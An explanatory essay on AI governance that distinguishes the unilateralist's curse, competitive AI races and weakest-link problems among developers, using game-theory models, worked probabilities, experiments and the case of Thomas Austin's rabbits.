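# The unilateralist's curse, AI races and weakest-link problems: how they differ and what each calls for

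## Three explanations and the terms they use

Several companies and some governments are trying to build AI systems far more capable than today's, and many of the people doing this work think such systems could cause a catastrophe. A dangerous system can appear even if most of those able to build it would rather wait. Writers on AI governance explain this in three ways. One is the *unilateralist's curse*, in which many actors can each take a step alone and each makes honest errors in judging its value. Harmful steps then happen too often, because the most optimistic actor decides. Another is a *race*, in which the advantage of being first is large enough that an actor gains by giving up safety for speed. The third is a *weakest-link problem*, in which the protection everyone gets equals the least that anyone contributes, so restraint works only if all hold back. People often confuse the three,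 partly because all of them can end with someone building a dangerous system.

### One case told three ways

Suppose five developers each have the chips, staff and money to build a certain system. Four would rather not build it, but the fifth goes ahead. An outsider who knows only this cannot tell whether the cause is the unilateralist's curse, a race or a weakest-link problem.

Perhaps the fifth developer misjudged the risk. Suppose that all five want what is best for the world, and that each would build the system if its *catastrophe probability*, the chance that building it ends in disaster for everyone, were below 1%. The true figure is 5%. Four developers estimate it at 3%, 4%, 6% and 8%, and the fifth at 0.5%. The fifth underestimates the risk the most, and because any of the five can act alone, the system gets built.

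Or perhaps the fifth developer started because it wanted to be first. It puts the risk at 5%, as the others do, but the first developer to have the system will take most of the market, and the fifth thinks that prize outweighs its own share of the danger. The other four see it start and hurry to catch up, because coming second would expose them to the same danger with none of the reward. All five end up worse off than if none had started.

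In the last version, the four drafted a promise to hold back but could not get the fifth to join. That made the fifth a *holdout*, an actor that stays outside such an agreement. If one system is enough for a disaster, a promise kept by only four of the five developers gives no protection, and the four soon have little reason to keep it. The fifth may have doubted that the others would keep the promise, disliked the terms, or answered to a government that forbade it to sign. Its motive could also be one of the two already described, so this explanation does not exclude the others.

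*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) assumes that every agent acts for the common good. It adds in a note that self-interested agents can go wrong in two ways. Either their own interest may conflict with the common good, or they may overestimate what an action is worth to themselves. Only the second, an error of judgment, resembles the curse.

The line between the curse and the holdout case is less clear. The published version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), describes five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project with worldwide effects. Four agree to take a majority vote and abide by it. The fifth wants a vote too, but will go ahead whatever the result. The paper raises the question of whether the four should let it vote, since it would influence their decision without giving up any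 of its own freedom. A vote corrects for an error in one nation's estimate only if that nation accepts the outcome.

### Payoffs, strategies and equilibria

Comparing the three explanations requires a few terms from game theory, the study of situations in which each actor's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A *payoff* is a number for how good a result is for one actor, counting everything that actor cares about. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that gives an actor a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each actor, where no actor could get a higher payoff by changing only its own choice.

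*Game Theory*, a chapter of Dan Hendrycks's textbook the AI Safety Book, argues that an AI race could continue even when all parties agree that it carries a high risk of catastrophe, because an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Each actor does the best it can given what the others are doing, and no actor can bring about the better result alone.

The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. It began as an experiment in early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with these payoffs a hundred times, according to *Prisoner's Dilemma* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

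Here is a version with two AI developers, A and B, and invented payoffs. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is therefore A's dominant strategy, and it is also B's because the payoffs are symmetric. Both build and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each would gain by breaking it. The popular argument "if we don't build it, they will" has this form. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online forum post, explains this reasoning before rejecting it.

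Now suppose that building alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the lone builder also has to live with the danger.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will, and to defect otherwise. Neither choice is dominant any more, because A does best by holding back if B holds back and by building if B builds. The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one where both developers hold back and one where both build, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back. On average, holding back is worth 3*p* to A and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding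 back is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for holding back and 3*p* + 1 for building, so building is better however confident A is that B will hold back.

That threshold depends on the size of the numbers, but only their order determines which game it is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to argue against that case, and warns against giving the particular numbers much weight. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states competing to build superintelligence face a trust dilemma, the game in the second table. The two games are rival descriptions of the same competition, and they differ on whether a state would still want to race if it were sure its rival would not.

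A game can have a dominant strategy without being a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such a game, in which players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe play earns 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe play earns 1 and 0.6 respectively. Unsafe development dominates, just as building does in the prisoner's dilemma. But two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players only 1, so within a single round neither would do better if both had played safe. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock.

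The experiment's game becomes a dilemma because of a risk that builds up over the whole race. Without that risk, two players who always play safe can expect 59 points for every 68 that two unsafe players can expect. Once the accumulated risk of unsafe play passes about 13%, the unsafe players' 68 falls below 59, and both players would do better if both stayed safe, even though unsafe play is still the tempting choice in every round. Whether the players face a dilemma therefore depends on the size of the risk, which is what the developers disagreed about in the first version of the five-developer case.

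### Public goods and free riding

Two more terms, *public good* and *free riding*, come from economics. A good is *excludable* if someone can restrict it to particular people, and *rivalrous* if enjoying it uses it up. A public good, such as clean air, is neither. Knowledge of how to make AI systems safe is also a public good if whoever finds it publishes it. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it.

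Suppose each of five developers can pay for a safety research programme that costs it 10 and is worth 4 to every developer, including itself. Whatever the others do, a developer that pays loses 6, because it spends 10 and gains 4. If all five pay, each ends up with 20 − 10 = 10. If four pay, the fifth gets 16 without paying. If every developer reasons this way, nobody pays and all get zero. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes the same problem among farmers with a shared irrigation project. Each farmer would earn $22 if all contributed, but each does better by leaving the work to the others, so all earn nothing. The textbook treats this as a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players.

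### The trouble with "collective-action problem"

Each of these situations has been called a collective-action problem in the literature, but the term does not always mean the same thing.

*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021), a research review, defines collective action broadly, as any actions by two or more agents that combine in some way to achieve a result. Under this definition, error, rivalry or a missing signature could each cause a collective action failure, so all three versions of the five-developer case qualify.

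Juvshik's *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* gives the narrowest of the three explanations. It discusses the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Juvshik compares AI to a city subway, where everyone benefits if everyone pays, but each passenger benefits still more by not paying. Similarly, a company that kept training during a pause would get ahead of the others and later benefit from the safer AI that their caution had made possible. He concludes that good intentions are not enough and that governments need enforceable rules, with heavy fines or closure for those who break them.

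The comparison works for safety research, where most of the benefit remains if one contribution is missing. It works much less well for the five developers. A subway still runs if one passenger in five jumps the barrier, but if one developer in five builds a system that can cause a global disaster, the caution of the other four doesn't keep anyone safe, including the fifth. *The Free Rider Problem*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the conditions under which the incentive to free ride tends to arise. One is that each member's benefit depends mainly on how much the others contribute. Here, the fifth developer's safety depends just as much on its own choice.

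Most authors fall somewhere between these two uses. Michael Taylor's *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'* defines a collective-action problem roughly as one in which rational egoists are unlikely to succeed in cooperating for their common interests, and treats public goods as only some of the cases. *Collective Action Problems* in the AI Safety Book likewise concerns agents who pursue their own interest and together produce an outcome none of them wants. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, applies the phrase to an economic model of firms racing towards artificial general intelligence. Definitions based on self-interest readily cover the race but not the honest mistake, since the agents in the unilateralist's curse are altruists. The curse is also hard to place under the Stanford entry, which allows that people may be wrong about where their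 interests lie but separates collective-action problems from coordination problems, in which interests do not conflict and the obstacle is missing information. A case in which one of five altruists makes a bad estimate looks more like a coordination problem.

From here on, a *collective-action problem* is any situation in which actors who each choose sensibly for themselves reach a result worse for all of them than one they could have had. This broad definition includes the curse, because an altruist who acts on its best estimate is choosing sensibly. The term *free riding* is kept for that specific problem.

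*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a review by de Neufville and Baum, sorts collective action problems in several ways. One important distinction, according to de Neufville's (2021) summary, is whether individuals' interests align with those of the group. They mostly align when developers try to settle on a common platform, and they diverge in a competitive race. Collective action is generally easier when they align. The review also distinguishes cases by whether the goods at stake are excludable or rivalrous, and by whether success depends mainly on a single actor or requires many to contribute.

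The race fits this scheme well. De Neufville notes that a race might bring beneficial AI sooner, and that it becomes dangerous when an actor's interest in winning conflicts with the general interest in safety. The curse fits less well, because the actors' interests align completely and the result is still bad. In an assurance game, too, both sides want the same outcome but may miss it because they don't trust each other. Whether interests align therefore distinguishes the race from the curse, but a group whose interests align may still be unsafe. For the weakest link, where a single refusal undoes everyone else's effort, the relevant question is the one about single actors and many.

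### What each explanation would have to change

Each explanation calls for a different change. If the fifth developer misjudged the risk, either its judgement has to improve or its power to act on that judgement alone has to be limited. If it wanted to be first, the incentives have to change, through a smaller benefit from winning or a larger penalty for recklessness. If the other four could not get it to join their agreement, they need terms that it will accept and a way for each of the five to check that the rest are complying.

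A measure that addresses one of these causes may not address the others. Suppose the fifth developer learns for certain that the other four will hold back. If its only reason for building was that it was too optimistic, it now has reason to distrust its own estimate, because four competent judges with the same aims have looked at the same system and decided against it. If it stayed outside the agreement because it feared another developer would cheat, it now has the assurance it lacked, and with the payoffs of the assurance game it does better by holding back. But if it wants to be first and the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, it still builds, now knowing that no other developer will compete with it.

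## The unilateralist's curse as honest error among many actors

In the first version of the five-developer case, the fifth developer built a dangerous system because it badly underestimated the risk. This can easily happen even when all five are equally good judges, because each can act alone and a single large mistake by any of them is enough for the system to be built.

The name comes from the *winner's curse* in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has paid too much, and this becomes more likely as the number of bidders grows. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse has the same structure, except that each actor in their model wants to do what is good for everyone, while a bidder wants a purchase that is good for itself.

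### How the model works

Suppose that each of *N* actors can take a certain step alone. The step has a true value *V\**, which is negative if it does more harm than good. No actor knows *V\**, so each forms an estimate, equal to *V\** plus a random error, and takes the step if its estimate is above zero.

When *V\** is negative, an actor's estimate comes out above zero only if its error is larger than −*V\**. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. A single actor then holds back, correctly, with probability *F*(−*V\**). If the errors are independent, all *N* actors hold back with probability *F*(−*V\**) multiplied by itself *N* times. The probability that at least one of them takes the harmful step is therefore

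*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*.

If a step has *V\** = −1 and errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, an actor goes wrong when it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. With four actors, the probability that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.841⁴, or 49.9%. Bostrom and colleagues describe it as passing 50% at four, which is slightly too high. The probability is 57.8% with five actors, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty.

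Each of the twenty is still right 84% of the time, as a lone actor would be, and their average estimate is still close to −1. But the highest estimate determines the outcome, and it tends to rise with the number of actors. On average, the highest of five estimates is 1.16 above the true value, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above it. So with five actors and a true value of −1, the highest estimate averages slightly more than zero, even though no actor tends to be optimistic.

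Bostrom and colleagues compare this with Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. According to the theorem, if the members of a group are each more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently, their combined judgement becomes more reliable as the group grows. The highest individual estimate, however, becomes less reliable with more members.

The group rarely misses a good step. If *V\** is +1, it does so only when all five actors underestimate the value by more than 1, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. If a step instead needs everyone, any one actor can block it, and the group errs towards missing good steps.

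There is no curse if every actor knows *V\** exactly, because *F*(−*V\**) is then 1 and *P* is zero for any number of actors. The same is true if errors have a low enough upper limit, a case covered in an endnote to the 2013 version by Bostrom and colleagues. For example, if nobody ever overestimates by more than 0.9, nobody will take a step with a value of −1, even if a thousand actors could. But if overestimates of more than 1 are possible, however rare, *P* approaches 1 as the number of actors grows.

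### What the model assumes

Better motives would not help, because every actor is already assumed to aim at the common good. This assumption also rules out disagreement about values. A reader's comment on the online forum post *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that the conclusion no longer follows if the actors have fundamentally different values. There is then no single *V\** for them to misjudge, and an actor that goes ahead may fully understand the consequences but care about different things.

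In the model, the step must also have the same value whoever takes it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, gives a reason to doubt that this holds in practice. An actor with poor judgement is more likely both to take a harmful step and to carry it out badly. In that case the model understates the damage.

The assumption fails in a more important way if an actor thinks that a technology would be safer in its own hands than in a rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two competitors trying to build artificial general intelligence, calls this situation the "unilateralist's curse". It finds that if an actor trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's, it has more reason to move first the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. Bostrom and colleagues describe nearly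 the opposite. In their model, the actor that moves is the one that sees the least harm in the step, and it would have no reason to hurry if it shared the others' view. The actor in the preemption model races because it is worried about a rival.

Individual errors have to be unbiased, meaning that overestimates and underestimates are equally likely and equally large. People tend to favour their own ideas, as the essay on digital minds notes, and this makes harmful steps more likely. If every actor overestimates by 0.5 on average, the risk for a step with *V\** = −1 rises from 15.9% to 30.9% for one actor and from 57.8% to 84% for five. The 2013 version of the paper treats this optimism as a separate problem, because it would mislead even a single actor. The curse is the additional risk from having several actors.

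Independence matters for the same reason. If all five actors relied on the same evidence and made the same error, they would all act or all hold back, and the risk would be 15.9%, as it is for one actor. Real actors usually share some evidence and assumptions, so for errors of this size the risk lies between 15.9% and 57.8%.

The curse also requires that one actor can take the step alone. If the step needed any two of the five, the risk would fall from 57.8% to 18.1%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gives an example in which one optimist can do little damage. A researcher uses a computer search to find a promising malaria drug, and the search flags possible side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because drug development has many later stages that test for this kind of danger.

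Another assumption is that each actor follows its own estimate without considering what it might infer from the others' inaction. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that fully rational altruists would not do this. Suppose five scientists must each decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time. A scientist with a favourable impression can reason that her choice matters only if the other four stay silent. If they are following their own impressions, their silence means that all four think publication harmful. With one favourable impression against four unfavourable ones, the chance that publication is good is 1 in 28, so she should stay silent too.

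But if all five reasoned like this, none would publish, whatever their impression, and nobody could learn anything from the others' silence. The stable outcome is that a scientist with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time, about 15% in the post's example of fifteen scientists. In that example, acting rationally lowers the risk that someone publishes a harmful paper from 99%, if all fifteen simply follow their impressions, to about 43%, which is still high.

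Most people seem to fall short of even that. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. The participants had the same goal but different information, and any one of them could impose a risky event on everyone. They usually did so too often. But they also disliked being the only one responsible for a bad outcome, and this reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. So the formula may overstate the risk among a handful of developers who all believe that a mistake could be catastrophic.

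### Are very harmful steps safe from the curse?

One objection is that the curse matters only for slightly bad steps, because no well-meaning actor will take an obviously terrible one. The figures for errors of standard deviation 1 appear to support this.

| True value of the step | One actor | Five actors | Twenty actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 57.8% | 96.8% |
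| −2 | 2.3% | 10.9% | 36.9% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

With five actors, tripling the harm from −1 to −3 cuts the risk from 57.8% to under 1%. The expected loss (harm times probability) also falls, from 0.58 to 0.02. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* similarly argues that in real cases where special caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people widely understand the dangers, and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

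The objection is correct as long as the errors stay the same size, but the risk depends on how large the harm is compared with a typical error. If the standard deviation of the errors is 3 instead of 1, the probability that at least one of five actors takes a step with *V\** = −3 is 57.8%, the same as it was for *V\** = −1, and the expected loss is now 1.7. For five actors, the expected loss is greatest when the harm is about one standard deviation of the errors. People who can judge a technology well will therefore make only mildly harmful mistakes, but disastrous ones are possible when people judge it badly.

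The same calculation works for the catastrophe probability. In the five-developer case, a developer builds only if it estimates the 5% risk at below 1%, which is too low by a factor of more than five. Suppose that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and that an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the true risk by a fixed factor. If that factor is two, the probability that at least one of the five builds is about 5%. If it is five, the probability is 57.8%, even though the system and its dangers are the same.

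It is hard to say which of these is closer to the truth for advanced AI. Armstrong argues that people have little data on rare disasters and must rely on theoretical models, so different actors reach very different views and the curse gets worse. He thinks existing institutions keep it under control in many ordinary situations. He makes exceptions for rare extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he thinks future AI falls into all three categories.

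Surveys show wide disagreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. This is only indirect evidence about the size of the errors, because the respondents may have had different outcomes in mind and few of them decide what a company builds. Still, if informed people disagree this much, it would be surprising if every developer's estimate were accurate to within a factor of two.

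The risk also depends on how the errors are distributed. A normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare, and there is no particular reason to expect this when people judge something unprecedented. If the errors instead follow a distribution with the same standard deviation but more frequent extreme values (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), the risk for five actors at *V\** = −3 is 3.4%, about five times the figure in the table.

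Developers could also all be wrong in the same direction, for example because they rely on a safety test that misses the same danger in every system. Suppose, as before, that errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the step has *V\** = −2, but a flawed test makes all five actors overestimate its value by a further 1. The step then looks to them as a step worth −1 would, and the risk rises from 10.9% to 57.8%. A shared error of the same size in the cautious direction would lower it to 0.7%. If the two are equally likely, the average risk is 29%, so adding shared uncertainty to each actor's own errors can make a very harmful step much more likely. Only part of that risk comes from the curse, because a shared mistake would remain even if just one actor could take the step. Comparing the actors' estimates would not reveal such a mistake.

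### Thomas Austin's rabbits

Historical examples of the curse are hard to find because it is often unclear whether a unilateral step was harmful. In one case that Bostrom and colleagues describe, the American magazine the *Progressive* published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in 1979. Probably only four governments knew the secret, and each had decided to keep it. The magazine's staff thought that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake, and they say the same of the physicist Joseph Rotblat's decision in 1939 to tell colleagues that an atomic bomb might be possible.

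They regard the rabbits of Australia as a clearer case. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Victoria, had rabbits sent from England so that he could hunt them on his estate. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Twenty-four arrived on Christmas Day. Within about fifty years rabbits had spread across most of the continent, and by the late 1940s there were 600 million, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced*.

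Alves, Carneiro and colleagues used genetic data to test whether one release could have caused the invasion (*A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, 2022). Of 62 rabbits from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single related group spread over thousands of kilometres, and the researchers traced its ancestry to the part of England where Austin's family had caught the animals. They estimated that rabbits cost Australian agriculture about $200 million a year. Some doubt remains about how much other releases contributed. In a blog post for Rabbit-Free Australia, Cooke and Munday note large geographic gaps in the samples and think earlier rabbit populations probably played some part.

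Austin was not in a race. He gained nothing by being first, no rival was about to release rabbits if he did not, and he broke no agreement. He acted because he wanted to hunt, not for the common good, but his mistake was about the consequences. As a landowner, he had nothing to gain from a plague of rabbits.

It also fits the model less well because Austin was not unusually optimistic. Almost everyone seems to have misjudged the rabbits in the same way. Peacock and Abbott (2013), in *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, found more than 90 records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits in Australia before his shipment. His neighbours were glad to have some of his for sport. When the local newspaper, the *Geelong Advertiser*, warned him that his new animals might become a pest, it meant the hares that had come on the same ship,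 which died within a fortnight.

The number of people who could act still mattered, though more because of biology than opinion. Most of the earlier rabbits were domestic, and Peacock and Abbott think that native predators, especially cat-sized marsupials called quolls, killed off most of the early releases on the mainland. Austin's shipment included wild rabbits, which Alves and colleagues think were better able to survive there. Each release was another chance of disaster, and people who had seen earlier ones fail had little reason to expect the next to be different.

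## The race as a reward for being first

Thomas Austin would probably have left the rabbits in England if he had known what they would do. A developer in a race, however, may know exactly how dangerous its system is and still hurry, because a safer, slower project would come second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this with a simple model that later work on AI races often cites. It began as a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016.

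### A model of cutting corners

Suppose *n* teams are competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the contest ends when the first system is built.

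A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's system succeeds, and 0 if the winning system causes a disaster. The *enmity* between the teams, *e*, is how much worse the outcome is for a team when a rival's system succeeds than when its own does, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (as bad as disaster). Enmity in this sense doesn't require dislike, since a company that would lose its whole market to the winner has high enmity even if it admires the winner.

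The upper limit μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, the differences in capability between teams are usually larger than what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable and the least careful one wins.

Suppose five teams have μ = 1 and full enmity, and none knows its own capability or anyone else's. If all five choose complete safety, each wins 20% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.20. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 30%. One in ten of its victories would be a disaster, but its expected payoff still rises, to 0.27. The other four have the same reason to cut their safety, so complete safety cannot last.

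Safety stops falling when a further small cut costs a team as much as it gains. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/μ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth *s* to the team, while losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The team therefore gains *se*/μ for each unit of safety it gives up. The cost comes from the cases in which it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*, because its system is now more likely to cause a disaster. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

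*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

Safety cannot go above 1, so if μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety and there is no risk. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). Safety falls to zero only if μ does, because winning is worth little if it will probably end in disaster.

With μ = 1, five teams at full enmity choose a safety level of 0.2 and run an 80% risk of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.04, a fifth of what it would be if all of them chose complete safety. For five teams, the risk falls to 60% at half enmity and to zero at an enmity of 0.2 or less. Two teams at full enmity run a 50% risk.

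None of the teams has made an error. They all know that the winner's system will cause a disaster four times out of five, so a better estimate of the danger would not change what they do. Adding teams raises the risk because each team becomes less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, a larger group raises the risk because it is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic.

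### When knowing more makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues thought that the AI teams of 2013 knew almost nothing about their capabilities. The teams knew what resources they had, but not how hard the problem was. The paper also works out what happens when teams know more.

If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level at equilibrium is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the greatest risks because they will probably lose anyway, and extra danger hurts a team only if it wins.

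If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level *s* depends on Δ, its lead over the second-strongest. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its payoff would then be about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. The runner-up gains by overtaking only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

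For five teams and μ = 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about where they stand. Each team then has to go by the average case, in which a small cut in safety seldom changes who wins. If a team knows that a rival is just behind it, it can see that a small cut may decide the race.

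However, risk can be lower when every team knows all the capabilities than when each knows only its own, as the lower two rows of the table show. Armstrong and colleagues find this when enmity and μ are both low. When μ is high, private knowledge is safer, because the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. With public knowledge, the winner takes risks whenever the top two teams are close in capability. For two teams at full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both.

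Extra teams can also make the outcome safer, but only when each team knows just its own capability and μ is high, because with more teams the best one is less likely to be weak. At half enmity and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. At μ = 1, it rises from 56% with two teams to 72% with five.

These results suggest that openness about capabilities does not always make a race safer, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

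### An experiment with paying players

Real people may not calculate as the teams in the model do. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave. Their study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, is the one whose round-by-round payoffs form a Deadlock. They recruited participants online and matched them in anonymous pairs, with each player acting as a company in a technology race.

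In every round, safe development moved a player one step forward and unsafe development one and a half steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, on top of the points from each round. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players saw their current risk on the screen.

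Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The data did not support either of the expectations registered in advance: that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would affect how they played. The 10% group was added after players had behaved differently from what the researchers' original model predicted.

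The opponent's last move was a much better predictor of whether a player chose unsafe development. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The effect in the paper's title was weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both players had just played safe, but this was barely statistically significant in one version (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates were in the opposite direction. These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers say the findings should not be read as showing cause and effect.

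The experiment had no comparison group of people who faced the same risks without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. The setback hit only the winner, whereas the disaster in the Armstrong model hits everyone.

The rules gave players in the group with a maximum risk of 90% little reason to race. Against an opponent who always played safe, a player could expect 59 points by doing the same and only about 12 by always playing unsafe. Among the four simple strategies the researchers compared, the only equilibrium was for both players to start safe and then copy each other, which keeps both safe throughout. People in this group still chose unsafe development more than half the time. Some may have been responding sensibly to an unsafe opponent, but as pairs they chose it much more often than the rewards justified.

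### Moving fast without a reason to race

AI developers could be in the same position. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race even when the incentives do not make racing worthwhile. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament, and playing chess is a bad strategy for anyone who wants a prize.

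Her other image is of several cities, each trying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city that sees its neighbours hauling in horses learns that they want them, but not that it would be wise to have one.

Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify moving fast despite great harm to others, and to justify giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, on the grounds that they are bound to keep going. Both arguments depend on the incentives actually favouring speed. If developers are only mistaken about the danger, evidence might stop them, as it would in the unilateralist's curse.

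Her argument shows that AI developers' speed is poor evidence about their incentives, not that the developers are mistaken. A poor average outcome would not prove that they had miscalculated either, because *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* describes a model in which firms in a large enough market race even though achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) has negative expected value.

The same difficulty affects attempts to measure how much of the haste comes from the prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories finish this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take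 69 months and the probability is about 4%.

In this model, laboratories hurry partly because they want the commercial prize and partly because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. Gan estimates how much each reason contributes by removing them one at a time, and the result depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe probability when the probability at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

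These figures depend on Gan's assumption that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research. Gan then makes the contest for the prize as intense as it has to be for that choice to be worthwhile. Impatience and the ignored danger could explain less than a tenth of the pressure needed, so the prize has to supply the rest. If laboratories would move that fast out of habit or overconfidence, the model would wrongly attribute their speed to the prize.

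### How long does a lead last?

A better test is what a developer gains by being first. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the United States would gain much less from beating China than American politicians suppose. They note that competition in AI has no finish line, unlike the space race, which had one on the Moon. A country could win for good only by using its lead to conquer its rival, disable it or threaten it into submission.

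They also argue that knowledge about AI leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model too. A leader that speeds up may therefore also speed up its followers. Customers are also not tied to the company that got there first, because a chatbot does not become much more useful to each user as others join.

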